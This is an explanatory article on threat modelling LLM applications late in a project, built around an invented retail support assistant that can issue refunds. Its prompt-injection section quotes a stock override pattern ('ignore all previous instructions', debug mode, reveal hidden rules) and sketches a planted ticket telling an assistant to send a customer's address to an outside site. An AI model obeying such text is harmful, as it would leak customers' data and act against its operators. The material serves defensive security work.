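# Threat modelling an AI system after its core design is fixed

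## Threat modelling and the parts of an AI application

Threat modelling means working out, from a description of a system, how it could fail or how someone could misuse it, and deciding what to do about that. The result is a threat model, a written account of what the system is, what can go wrong with it, what its owners will do in response, and whether that response was enough. Practitioners developed the method for ordinary software, and they prefer to start before anyone has written much code. On an AI project, they may arrive after the team has chosen a model, written the prompts, loaded the documents, connected the tools and promised a release date. The method is the same, but some of its findings are much harder to act on late in a project.

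Most of the systems discussed here are applications that send text to a large language model (LLM), a program trained to generate text by predicting what comes next, and then display or act on its output. A hypothetical example is a retailer's support assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders and can issue refunds.

### The four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, by a working group of fifteen practitioners, organises threat modelling around four questions. A team answers the first, "What are we working on?", by describing the system. It answers the second, "What can go wrong?", by listing threats. The team then asks "What are we going to do about it?" for each threat, and finally reviews the whole exercise by asking "Did we do a good enough job?"

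The questions come from Adam Shostack, one of the fifteen, who refined them between 2006 and 2014. His book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* began with "What are you building?", as the extract in Packt's *How To Use This Book* shows. He now objects to that wording. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Adam Shostack (2024) argues that "building" leads a team to analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change, and that threat modelling can then become a way of endlessly reopening old decisions. He prefers to look at what people are changing now, because a proposed fix is more likely to fit in with work already under way. Someone who joins late can only partly follow this advice, because much of what could go wrong is in components the team considers finished.

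Shostack lists four kinds of answer to the third question: mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer the risk. If the retailer worries about wrongful refunds, it can cap the amount (mitigate), take the refund function away from the assistant (eliminate), release it anyway with a manager's agreement (accept), or buy insurance (transfer).

Shostack's fourth question is "Did we do a good job?", which the Manifesto's working group changed to "Did we do a good enough job?" He grants that their version suits organisations new to threat modelling, but thinks it weakens attention to the long run because it is hard to tell what "enough" is. However, a team with a fixed release date has to settle on some standard of "enough", even a rough one.

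The answers belong in a document. *Threat modeling in practice*, a guide from the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists the usual contents: a description of the system, the threats, the action for each threat, ways of checking that the actions worked, and a list of assumptions that people can challenge later. The assumptions are easy to skip when a system is new and everyone remembers the reasons for their choices, but they are much harder to write down a year later.

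### Data flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Teams commonly answer the first question by drawing a data flow diagram, a picture of where data sits and how it moves. It has four basic elements, which Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* defines roughly as follows. A process is a task that receives data and changes or redirects it. A data store keeps data, permanently or temporarily. An external entity is a person or system outside the team's direct control, such as a user or another company's service. A data flow is the movement of data between any of these.

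Such diagrams date from the 1970s. Security practitioners later added a fifth element, the trust boundary, which Shostack + Friends Blog calls the critical addition. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that its designers trust to different degrees. The link between a customer's browser and the retailer's server crosses one, because the customer controls the browser and the retailer controls the server.

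*Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article by Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, set out much of the method still in use. It describes trust boundaries as perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram and gives some rules for spotting a bad diagram. Data does not appear from nowhere, so every data store needs a writer and a reader. Data also does not move by itself, so a process must carry it. A diagram of the support assistant that shows a store of help documents with no arrow leading in breaks the first rule, because it should show who put the documents there.

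Hernan and colleagues also concede that checking every component does not prove the whole system secure. Threats often appear only when people join systems, because the combination breaks an assumption behind one of the parts. Their example is a system designed for non-internet use that someone later connects to the internet. An LLM application is usually a combination of this kind. The retailer may have written its refund function years ago for trained staff, and now a model that takes customers' text as input can call it.

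### STRIDE

The second question, what can go wrong, is open-ended, and people tend to answer it with whatever threats they remember. STRIDE is a checklist that helps them consider threats they might otherwise miss. The name stands for six categories of threat, each of which violates a property that a secure system should have. The meanings in the table follow Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, and the examples apply them to the invented support assistant.

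| Category | Meaning | Property violated | Example in the support assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone or something else | Authentication | A customer types another customer's name and order number, and the application treats this as proof of identity |
| Tampering | Changing data without authorisation | Integrity | An outsider edits a help article, and the assistant then quotes a false returns policy |
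| Repudiation | Denying responsibility for an action | Non-repudiation | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the logs do not show what triggered it |
| Information disclosure | Seeing data without permission | Confidentiality | An answer includes a stranger's address from an old support ticket |
| Denial of service | Overwhelming the system | Availability | A script sends very long questions until the month's budget for model calls runs out |
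| Elevation of privilege | Having permissions one should not have | Authorisation | A customer's message leads the assistant to call a function meant only for staff |

Repudiation is the least intuitive of the six STRIDE threat categories. Rose-Hulman's *STRIDE*, a summary taken from Shostack's book, says that a person's denial of an action can be honest or false, and that the designer has to consider what evidence exists in either case. This is awkward for an LLM application, where a refund may result from a combination of the customer's words, a retrieved document and the model's output.

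The categories that apply depend on the type of element. Hernan and colleagues treat processes as open to all six, data flows and data stores as open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities as open to spoofing and repudiation. Even a small diagram with three processes, two stores, six flows and one external entity therefore has 18 + 6 + 18 + 2 = 44 combinations. Hernan and colleagues advise focusing effort where exposure is greatest, which in practice means starting with the flows that cross a trust boundary.

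Microsoft's definition makes another company's service an external entity. If a team draws the retailer's rented model as one and follows the chart mechanically, it will check the model for only two of the six categories. It is safer to treat the model as a process wherever it runs.

STRIDE also has no category that naturally fits an assistant inventing a returns policy when no attacker is involved. Shostack prefers the plain wording "What can go wrong?" partly because people can answer it with problems that aren't on any checklist.

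### One request through an application

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of threats to LLM systems, defines such a system as a set of software components that use an LLM to fulfil some goal. Besides the model, the components can include a user interface, databases, connections to other software, and modules that process input and output. They vary with the system's purpose. The support assistant has most of the common components, and a request passes through them in order.

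A customer types that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her money back. This message is the user input. The application places a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, before the user input each time it calls the model. In this system prompt, the developer tells the model to be polite, follow the returns policy and refund no more than £50.

The next step is retrieval, in which the application searches a store of documents and adds the passages it finds to the model's input. It finds the returns policy and two old support tickets about kettles. The application also searches its memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations, and finds that this customer complained about a late delivery in March.

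The next part is prompt assembly, the code that joins instructions, user input, retrieved text and memory into the text the model receives. This code is often short and dull, and few people outside the development team will have read it. It is important for security because it is the last point at which the application can still track the source of each piece of text.

The model processes the assembled text and produces an answer to the customer or a request to use a tool, which is a function that reads data or acts outside the conversation. A tool request contains the function's name and details such as an order number and an amount. The application's ordinary code then carries out the call, usually with the application's permissions rather than the customer's. The result is added to the model's input, and the model runs again.

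Finally the application displays the output to the customer, and it saves a short note of the conversation to memory for next time.

For a threat model, the most useful fact about each part of an AI application is who can write to it, which is often more people and systems than the team expects.

| Part | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| User input | Any customer, and anyone who has taken over a customer's account |
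| System prompt | The developers, and anyone else with access to the file or settings page that holds it |
| Document store | Staff who edit help articles; customers too, if the store includes tickets or product reviews |
| Prompt assembly | The developers, and the suppliers of any software library they use for it |
| Model | The provider that trains and updates it, and whoever supplies data for further training |
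| Tool results | The owners of the systems behind the tools, and anyone whose text those systems hold, such as a customer's delivery notes |
| Output | The model, and so indirectly anyone whose text reached it |
| Memory | The application, drawing on earlier conversations, and so anyone whose text entered those |

Customers appear, directly or indirectly, in five of the eight rows, though only the first is labelled "user input". A diagram with one trust boundary between the customer's browser and the server misses the other routes. A ticket that a customer wrote last year is stored on the server and looks like the retailer's own data, but the retailer has no more reason to trust its wording now than when it arrived. Finding out who can write to what in a particular system takes some investigation, since the documentation may be missing or out of date.

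### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the application. In a typical case described by the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, the attacker tells the model to ignore all previous instructions, says it is now in debug mode, and asks for its hidden rules and any sensitive information it can access.

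Prompt injection is indirect when the injected text arrives through a document, email or web page. Suppose a customer writes in a support ticket that any assistant answering a question about kettles should first send the customer's address to a certain website. Months later another customer asks about a kettle, the application retrieves the ticket, and the instruction enters the model's input. The second customer is the victim, and the attacker did not need to take part in the conversation or know when it would happen.

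OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* uses the term more widely. It includes accidental direct injections, as when a user's innocent wording sets off behaviour that nobody intended, and jailbreaking, in which input leads a model to disregard its safety rules entirely. Accidental injections belong in a threat model too, but they call for less suspicion about where each piece of text came from.

Both forms are possible because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, which prompt assembly builds from the developer's rules, the customer's question and the old ticket. Providers mark which passages come from the developer and which from the user, and train models to give the developer's passages priority. But the marks are part of the same stream, and the priority is a learned tendency that no separate mechanism enforces.

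Databases once had a similar problem. If a program pastes a customer's words into a database command, a malicious customer can add commands of his own. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's words separately, so the database never treats the words as a command. Jason Soroko, a senior fellow at the security company Sectigo, says in remarks published by ReversingLabs that LLMs have no equivalent, so "every mitigation lowers probability without reaching zero". This is one expert's judgement, not a proven result, but it fits how the models work. How often an attack succeeds against a given model has to be measured.

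Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, in the 2026 edition of its list of risks, advises designers to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its output can reach. Prompt injection is more a way to cause STRIDE's six types of threat than a seventh type. For example, the ticket about kettles leads to information disclosure, and a similar ticket about refunds would lead to elevation of privilege.

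### The OWASP list and MITRE ATLAS

Developers and security teams use the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications to decide which weaknesses to look for first and what to do about each. OWASP (2026) published the current edition in August 2026. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, its first three categories are, in order, prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs). They are followed by supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption (use without limits, which can exhaust a service or a budget), misinformation, hidden context exposure (an attacker reading back the system prompt or other text not meant for users), weaknesses in the vectors and embeddings that retrieval relies on, and improper handling of the model's output. A threat model that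 cites a category by number should name the edition, because OWASP kept the ten categories of 2025 but reordered eight of them, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. A separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, available since December 2025, covers systems that act more independently.

Teams should treat prompt injection's first place in the OWASP ranking as expert opinion about danger rather than a count of past harm. OWASP compared its experts' votes with thousands of recorded incidents, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop it, so that fewer clean cases reach the public record. That explanation is plausible, but the public record cannot confirm it.

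MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Security teams use it to assess threats and to plan red teaming, in which they attack their own system as an adversary would. MITRE (2023), an American non-profit research organisation, modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue for conventional cyberattacks, and intends the two to complement each other. An ATLAS entry describes something an attacker does, often with a case study, whereas an OWASP category names a kind of weakness. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single phase of work, much of it on LLMs and agents, along with a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones. ATLAS now has monthly releases, so a threat model that relies on it should record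 which release the team consulted.

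## When a threat model counts as late, and what lateness costs

A threat model is late for a design decision if the decision was settled before anyone asked what could go wrong with it. A decision is settled once other work depends on it, so that reversing it means redoing that work. That dependence makes a finding hard to act on. Dates are therefore a poor guide to lateness, though people often call a threat model late because work on it started after the design phase or in the week before launch.

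By this definition, one threat model can be late for some decisions and on time for others. At the retailer, it may be late for the document store, which support staff have spent four months filling, but on time for the refund function, which the developers plan to connect next week. Lateness also comes in degrees, depending on how much work has already been built on a decision, which may be an afternoon's or a year's.

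### A two-week prototype and a year-old project

Suppose a developer at the retailer builds the support assistant in two weeks as an experiment. She connects it to the database through her team's account because that account already works, and the account can read every customer's orders. The sales department likes the demonstration and opens the assistant to 500 customers. Those customers now expect answers about old orders, the help desk has moved two people to other work, and every database query in the code relies on an account that can read everything. Narrowing the account's access would mean rewriting the queries and giving customers a worse service for a while. A threat model done at this point is already late for the decision about the account's access, even though by the calendar it is about as early as one could be.

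Suppose another team has worked on its assistant for a year, but has always called the model through one small piece of code, with a set of tests that runs overnight. If the team can swap the model in a day, very little depends on the choice of model, and a security practitioner who objects in month twelve to how the provider handles data is not too late. The team should try the swap before counting on it, though, because developers tend to adjust their prompts to suit one model, and a day of coding can lead to weeks of rewording and retesting.

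Contracts, staffing, customers' habits, approvals and stored data can all depend on a decision, just as code can, but a developer estimating how long a change would take may count only the code. Some consequences also can't be undone. If the assistant has already sent a year of customer addresses to an outside provider, switching providers protects only the addresses it hasn't sent yet.

### Why security arrives late

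Threat models often come late because a prototype has become a product. A developer's blog post from June 2026, tianpan.co's *The AI Feature Your CTO Funded That Your Security Team Will Not*, describes an AI feature that gets its budget in January and a light legal review in March, because everyone regards it as a prototype. Engineers build on it for months. On the first day of the launch review in late July, the security team finds blocking problems with permissions, data leaks, the location of the provider's data processing and prompt injection. The post also describes how decisions get settled without anyone making them. The feature keeps whatever permissions the prototype's account had, and its provider is whichever one supplied the first programmer's software kit. The post names no company and offers no data, so it only illustrates the pattern.

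The best direct evidence comes from ordinary software. *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) reports on ten interviews, most about an hour long, held between August 2022 and February 2023 with 13 security practitioners from seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. Four practitioners worked in finance, four in transport, three in the public sector, and one each in energy and the marine sector. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre sponsored the study and supplied the contacts. The researchers labelled transcript passages by topic and looked for recurring themes.

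The participants agreed that early threat modelling is useful, but they often didn't manage it. Most of their organisations had adopted it only in the previous five or six years, and the security teams had a backlog of high-risk applications without a threat model. One participant said they were catching up, "which means you're mostly threat modeling on applications that are already live". Work on the backlog left less time for new projects, so some of those could also go live without a threat model and add to the backlog.

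Teams also brought security in late because of deadlines. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a longer account of the same interviews, quotes a participant whose colleagues sometimes asked for a finished threat model within two weeks. This can happen where a threat model is mandatory before release, because a team can satisfy the rule at the last moment, when the findings are least useful to it.

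Some participants found problems they could no longer fix. One spoke of "actually quite insurmountable problems in the software". Another remark, about systems already in the field, was "what can you still do, right?" Fixing a flaw could mean interfering with other teams' decisions. Where the business wanted to deploy quickly, deciding what to do with the findings took a lot of discussion. Late sessions were also long, because they had to cover a whole application and often began with correcting out-of-date diagrams. By contrast, participants described a case in which threat modelling before the organisation bought the software later prevented a specific ransomware attack.

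How common any of this is is unknown. Verreydt and colleagues give no counts because counts from 13 people would suggest false precision. Most of the participants were advocates of threat modelling, and the sample included no organisation that had tried it and given up. The researchers did not study AI projects, and their interviews ended about three months after ChatGPT's release. Still, the causes they found were mostly a shortage of security staff and pressure to release, and AI projects probably face both.

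Survey figures for AI show whether organisations check their systems, but not how early. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations with a process to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once, so more than a third had no process. According to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey had 804 respondents in 92 countries, including executives, academics and public-sector security leaders.

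The rise is large, but an organisation that checks once, just before launch, counts towards the 64% the same as one that examines the design in the first week. "AI tools" may also include products that the organisation bought and did not help design. The question also doesn't specify what the assessment involves, and the term covers several quite different exercises.

### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and compliance audits

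Penetration testers attack a running system within an agreed scope and report what they broke. A red team starts from an attacker's goal, such as getting a refund for an order that never existed, and tries any permitted route to it, often without warning the staff who are supposed to notice. Compliance auditors compare a system and its paperwork with a list of requirements. A threat modeller works from the design and asks what must be true for each settled decision to be safe. These conditions are design assumptions, whether or not anyone wrote them down.

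A penetration tester working on the retailer's assistant might find a prompt that produces a £50 refund on a stranger's order. A red team might get the same refund by planting text in an old support ticket, and learn that nobody in the finance department noticed. An auditor might confirm that the retailer keeps its refund logs for the required period. A threat modeller would point out that the refund function accepts whatever order number the model supplies, so the design is safe only if the model never supplies the wrong one. The developers could block the tester's prompt, remove the ticket and pass the audit, and the model could still supply the wrong order number.

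Participants in the Dutch study said that a threat model made a penetration test easier to prepare, and that penetration tests tended to bring up problems that teams had left unresolved. One suggested using test results to look for missing threats and wrong assumptions in the threat model. Another warned against treating the threat model as a mere starting document for the test, because the discussion then got stuck in technical detail. Participants were warier of compliance. In the longer report by Sion and colleagues, one said that external supervisors "just want a list, and ticked off", and several feared that a compulsory threat model would become the same sort of exercise.

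### The argument that late fixes cost more

Much of the case for early threat modelling rests on money. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. As a project goes on, more and more work comes to depend on an early design choice.
2. Correcting the choice means redoing that work.
3. Redoing it costs far more than getting the choice right at the start would have cost.
4. Someone who had looked at the start could have found the flaw.

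If all four hold, an early search for flaws pays for itself, provided that the search is cheap enough.

The amount of work that depends on a design choice plausibly grows over time. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) quotes the software author Steve McConnell's observation that changing one sentence in a requirements document can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of user instructions. But hardly any work comes to depend on some choices, as the year-old project with the replaceable model shows, and a team can arrange its code to keep it that way.

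A team can also often avoid redoing the work by adding a compensating control, a measure that limits the harm from a false assumption while leaving the settled decision in place. The retailer could have a staff member approve every refund without changing the assistant's design. This adds running costs, but the argument is about the cost of redoing work.

Whether the increase is as large as the argument requires is a matter of measurement, and here the evidence is worse than its reputation.

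### Where the 100-fold figure comes from

People who make the argument often say that a flaw costs 100 times as much to fix late as early. Menzies and colleagues traced the citations for this figure, nearly all of which led to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or his related work. Boehm's chart drew on large systems of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. It showed the cost rising about 100-fold for large projects, even before delivery, and much less for small ones. The individual data points are not public, and for two of the four companies it is unclear whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

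Another version has less evidence behind it. Roger Pressman's textbook on software engineering gives the cost of correcting an error as 1 unit during design, 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. *Rubric*, an online page that checks the claim, traces it to IBM course notes from 1981, credited to a "Systems Sciences Institute" that there is little evidence ever existed. Hillel Wayne, in his newsletter Computer Things, goes further and says the study behind the popular chart doesn't exist, relying on an exhaustive search by the software writer Laurent Bossavit. The figure is still used in security. For instance, the Synopsys vendor page *cost to fix bugs during each sdlc phase* cites the IBM institute in its advice to fix bugs and security issues early.

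Copying also changed the meaning of a chart described in the essay *Diseased disciplines*. The original claim was that defects from the early phases cost more the later they are detected. In the misquoted version, the claim became that defects detected after release cost more the earlier they were introduced. An earlier article in the same chain acknowledged that its study had not accurately recorded the time engineers spent on fixes and had used averages from other studies instead.

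The idea could still be true despite its bad sourcing, and some newer estimates do show an increase. Berry, a software engineering researcher at the University of Waterloo, lists them alongside the older ones. If fixing a requirements error immediately costs 1, a 2016 estimate puts the cost of fixing it in testing at 6.7, and the highest average in a 2017 estimate is 24. Figures from a 2010 NASA report range from 21 to 186, depending on which of three methods was used. This range is so wide that it gives a team very little help with its own decision.

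### What Menzies and colleagues measured

Menzies and colleagues tested the belief on 171 software projects from 45 organisations in six countries, dating from 2006 to 2014. The projects included banking systems, web portals and medical devices. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of about two months. All followed the Team Software Process, a method of planning and tracking work in which developers log their time to the minute and record the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect.

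The researchers calculated a time per defect by dividing the time developers spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. They then grouped the defects by the phases in which they began and were removed, kept only combinations with at least 30 examples, and looked for significant differences between early and late removal. The table gives times in minutes for defects that began in the requirements or the design. The slow cases are at the 90th percentile, meaning one defect in ten took longer.

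| Where the developers removed the defect | Requirements defect, median | Requirements defect, slow case | Design defect, median | Design defect, slow case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design review | 10 | 34 | 11 | 37 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 | 8 | 28 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 | 9 | 33 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 | 11 | 41 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 | 17 | 75 |
| System test | 24 | 126 | 13 | 40 |
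| Acceptance test | – | – | 14 | 44 |

Design defects took a median of 14 minutes to fix in acceptance testing, when users try the system, compared with 11 minutes in the first design review. The study's only statistically significant increase was for defects from the planning phase, which took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, three times the 8 minutes they took in an early review.

The study is much better documented than the work it challenges. It is strong evidence against a general law of 100-fold growth, but weaker evidence that fixing defects late takes no extra effort. Times within each group vary so much that the statistical test could not distinguish 33 minutes from 13 minutes for requirements defects. Two of the four researchers worked for the institute that created the Team Software Process, whose main purpose is to remove risk early, and the developers had fixed 44% of the defects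 before any coding began. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about projects run in other ways. They suggest that the effect may be a relic of the punch-card era or may survive only in very large systems.

### Ordinary defects and design flaws

This result probably doesn't cover the flaws that a threat model finds, even though the table has columns for design defects. Menzies and colleagues count as a defect any change needed to make a finished piece of work correct, and about a quarter of their defects were simple corrections to documentation. A design defect that takes 14 minutes to fix is probably something like a wrong field name in an interface description. Changing whose permissions the refund function uses would take longer than that, and longer than the 44 minutes of the slow case.

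A serious design flaw could also be missing from their data. The logs cover fixes that developers made, so they would contain no fixing time for a problem that a team judged impossible to fix, as some did in the Dutch organisations. The data stop at delivery, before customers and other systems begin to depend on the software. The researchers also did not separate severe defects from trivial ones, and they measured delay in phases, which does not reflect how many other components use the flawed one.

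They acknowledge this limit in their discussion, where they separate baseline architecture, such as the design of an aircraft carrier, from smaller projects within it, such as radar displays. They say bad early decisions about the architecture may still be too expensive to change, even if the smaller projects can change course easily. In one older case from their review, the difference was moderate. On a missile defence system of a million lines, design changes, including changes to the architecture, took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests. Boehm attributed the moderate difference to the project's effort to remove architectural risk early. *True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming*, a set of slides from Waterloo, also ranks architectural defects as harder to fix than design defects, and design defects as harder to fix than mistakes in the code.

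So it is reasonable to expect that a flaw in a settled decision costs more to correct than it would have at the start, but there is no good figure for how much more. None of these measurements comes from an application built on an LLM. A practitioner who tells a product manager that a finding will cost 100 times more to fix after launch is repeating a number with no known connection to their project. A list of the work that depends on the decision, with an estimate for each item, is more persuasive, and it may be short.

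### The case for waiting

The argument often fails at its last step, because no one could have found the flaw at the start. Participants in the Dutch study warned that threat modelling can begin too early, when its scope is still ill-defined. In the first week of the retailer's project, nobody knows whether the assistant will issue refunds. The team might spend an afternoon on refund fraud and then drop the feature, or leave refund fraud out of the threat model because refunds aren't in the plan yet. An early threat model also goes out of date as the design changes, and Verreydt and colleagues found that teams seldom revisit their threat models.

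A team can observe a finished system. It has real permissions, real documents in its store and logs of what customers typed. A tester can send the model the same injected instruction a thousand times and count how often it works, whereas before the system exists the team can only guess at that rate.

A threat model made after a system is built can also help with later changes. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, interviewed 25 open-source developers, almost all of whom considered threats informally as they occurred to them. One did a full STRIDE analysis only after building the project, then frequently consulted the analysis when changing security-related code. This is a single case, but it fits Shostack's advice to focus on what people are changing now.

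These points are a better argument for adding a later threat model than for skipping the early one. Logs record only what has already happened, and tests cover only what the testers thought to try. Many flaws are visible in a design sketch. For example, anyone told that a model will read customers' text and also choose the order number for a refund can see the problem before any code exists, when the fix may be one sentence in the design. It is much harder to foresee how often an injection will succeed or which old tickets a search will return, but a team can often change a filter or a search setting late without affecting anything else. Delay therefore causes more trouble for questions about who can write to what and whose permissions a tool uses than for questions about how the system behaves.

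## Finding out what was actually built

A practitioner needs an up-to-date description of the system to work out who can write to what and whose permissions a tool uses. Late in a project, there may not be one. Documents fall out of date, as the Dutch practitioners found, and each developer tends to know one part of the system well and the rest by hearsay. The practitioner therefore has to build a description from the running system and ask the developers to correct it.

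### Designed, built and configured

By the time a project is late, there are usually three versions of the system. The system as designed exists in documents and in people's memories of planning meetings. The system as built is the code. The system as configured is what runs today, with its current settings, permissions, documents and model version. At the retailer, they might differ like this:

| Question | As designed | As built | As configured today |
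|---|---|---|---|
| What can the assistant search? | Help articles by staff | Help articles and closed support tickets, because the articles answered too few questions | Articles, tickets and product reviews, which a manager switched on in May |
| What limits a refund? | The refund function rejects anything over £50 | Only a sentence in the system prompt mentions £50 | The sentence now mentions £200, because someone edited it for a sale and never changed it back |
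| Which account queries the database? | One that sees only the current customer's orders | Whichever account the settings file names | The prototype's account, which can read every order |
| Which model answers? | The version the team tested | Whatever the provider supplies under a general name | A version the provider released last week |

Someone who read only the design document would find none of these problems. Reading the code would reveal the tickets and the missing check on refunds, but the product reviews, the £200 limit and the powerful account show up only in the live system. An attacker faces the live system, so that is the version to model. The design document and code are still useful, because a difference between versions often marks a change nobody reviewed.

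Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, guidance from February 2026, likewise says that threat modelling works only when it starts from the system "as it truly operates, not the simplified version of design docs". For an AI system, this means knowing how people really use it, how the application assembles and transforms prompts and memory, which outside data it takes in and how far it trusts that data. It also means knowing which tools the system can call, whether it acts on its own or only when asked, and where a human has to approve an action. Microsoft also asks how the system enforces those approvals. For example, a rule that staff must approve large refunds may exist only as an instruction in the system prompt.

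Microsoft also calls prompt assembly "a first-class security boundary", because assumptions about trust build up there as code retrieves, transforms, stores and reuses text. The practitioner should draw prompt assembly as its own process and read its code line by line. She might find a step that puts the returns policy and a customer's old ticket under the same heading, "company information", after which no later step can tell them apart. She should also find out what the code drops when the text is too long for the model.

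Microsoft's guidance adds that many teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their most obvious boundaries. It gives no figures, but the claim fits the older observation that threats often appear when people join systems.

### Scope, release date and inventory

In the first conversation, the team should establish what it will release, to whom and when. An assistant that answers 500 existing customers and cannot issue refunds needs a much smaller threat model than one that issues refunds to anybody. It also helps to know whether a contract, an advertising campaign or a manager's preference determines the release date, since some dates are easier to move than others. If another department owns the order database, the team can leave the database's internals out of scope, but should still record in the threat model what requests the assistant can make to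 it.

The practitioner then lists the parts of the system. For each one she needs a source better than someone's recollection.

| Item | What to record | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Provider, exact version and who can change it, including small models that filter, summarise or index text | The code that makes the calls, the provider's account page, recent bills |
| Prompts | The full text and everyone who can edit it | The code repository and any settings page |
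| Indexes | Every source of documents, how often it reloads and who can add to it | The loading scripts and a sample of the live index |
| Memory stores | What the application saves, about whom and for how long | The stored records themselves |
| Tools | What each tool can read, change or send | The tool's code and the functions it calls |
| Identities | The account behind each tool and query, and what that account may do | The live permission settings |

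Bills are useful because they can show a model that nobody mentioned, such as one that a contractor added to summarise tickets overnight.

Tools need the most care, because their descriptions, the handiest record of what they do, are often wrong. A model selects a tool based on a short plain-language description, without access to the tool's code. *ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a weather tool that returns a forecast as promised but also reads a credentials file and sends its contents to an outside server. Earlier studies cited in the paper found mismatches between description and code in 10% to 13% of cases among tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. A mismatch can come from an attacker, or from a developer who changed the code without updating the description.

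Reading each tool separately isn't enough either. In another of their examples, one tool reads a secret key and keeps it in shared memory, another writes the shared memory to a log, and a third uploads the log to a debugging service. Each is harmless alone, but together they send the key to a company that never needed it.

Santra and colleagues built a program that traces such paths through an agent's source code, using a language model only for judgements that the code's structure cannot settle. In 43 real agents, it found 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials. The researchers confirmed by hand that each path existed in the code, and wrote working exploits for ten of the more serious findings. The developers ran these tests themselves. The program handles only Python and cannot analyse a remote service without its code. It reads the source before deployment, so it describes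 the system as built, and someone still has to check the current settings.

The program marks anything it can't resolve as unknown, never as safe. This is worth doing in a handwritten inventory too, because a blank cell in a spreadsheet tends to look harmless a week later.

### Checking the inventory of a retrieval system

If an application uses retrieval, comparing its inventory with a published model of retrieval systems can show what is missing. *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) draws on 43 publications to divide a retrieval system into 11 modules. Seven form a sequence: acquiring documents, preprocessing them, indexing them, preparing the query, searching, processing the results and generating the answer. Two more exist only in systems that index a graph of linked facts or handle material such as images. The last two, conversational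 memory and the orchestration of actions, are optional and run alongside the sequence.

Engineers often treat acquiring, preprocessing and indexing documents as a single job. Nouyep and colleagues separate them because an outsider may supply the documents at acquisition, whereas preprocessing and indexing happen inside the system. They put one trust boundary at acquisition and another where retrieved passages enter the model's prompt. If the retailer's inventory lists only a "document index", it doesn't show where customers' text enters the system.

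The model also uses six properties to describe a deployment. Rules tied to the values of those properties adjust a catalogue of 41 risks. The table shows these rules applied to the support assistant as it runs today.

| Property | Support assistant | Effect on the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Type of content | Text only | Removes five risks specific to graphs or other media |
| Source of documents | Staff and logged-in customers | None |
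| Network exposure | Public | None |
| Memory | On | None |
| Location of the model | A provider's cloud | Makes three confidentiality risks more serious |
| Can take actions | Yes | Adds orchestration as a point of attack |

The rules leave 36 of the 41 risks in place for the assistant, so they do little to shorten the work. They left 40 in Nouyep and colleagues' own example, an online shop's search engine that handles images. The properties are more useful as questions that the team has to answer correctly. If someone copied "internal" from the design document as the source of documents, the rules would mark four risks as less likely, including poisoning of the document store, even though customers' tickets have been in the index for months.

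The model is of little help with the refund function. It includes orchestration as a point of attack, but its catalogue contains no attack that uses orchestration, and none of the six properties records whose account an action runs under. One person extracted the catalogue from the literature, and the researchers have not yet tested it on production systems.

### Tracing real requests

The practitioner captures the full text that the application sends to the model, because an inventory of the system's parts doesn't show what the model receives. The capture is taken at the last point before the text leaves the application's code, since an earlier capture can miss text that a software library adds.

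Five or six requests are enough to start with if they differ. For the support assistant, she might choose a simple question, a question that retrieves old tickets, a refund, a conversation with a returning customer, and a conversation so long that the application has to cut something. She needs to capture every model call within each request. For a refund, the model may run once to look up the order and again after the order record comes back, and only the later call contains whatever the customer had typed earlier into the delivery notes. Real requests contain personal data, so the team should agree who may see the captures and when to delete them. A test account on the live system avoids most of this problem, though its history will be tidier than a real customer's.

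She then goes through each capture and labels every passage with everyone who could have written it, not only whoever did. The ticket about a kettle may come from an honest customer, but she labels it "any customer" because any customer could have put text there. Text that a model wrote takes the labels of whatever the model had read. If the application's memory holds the model's summary of a conversation, the customer in that conversation could have influenced the summary. She records any passage that nobody on the team recognises as a finding. Such a passage often turns out to be a library's default instructions.

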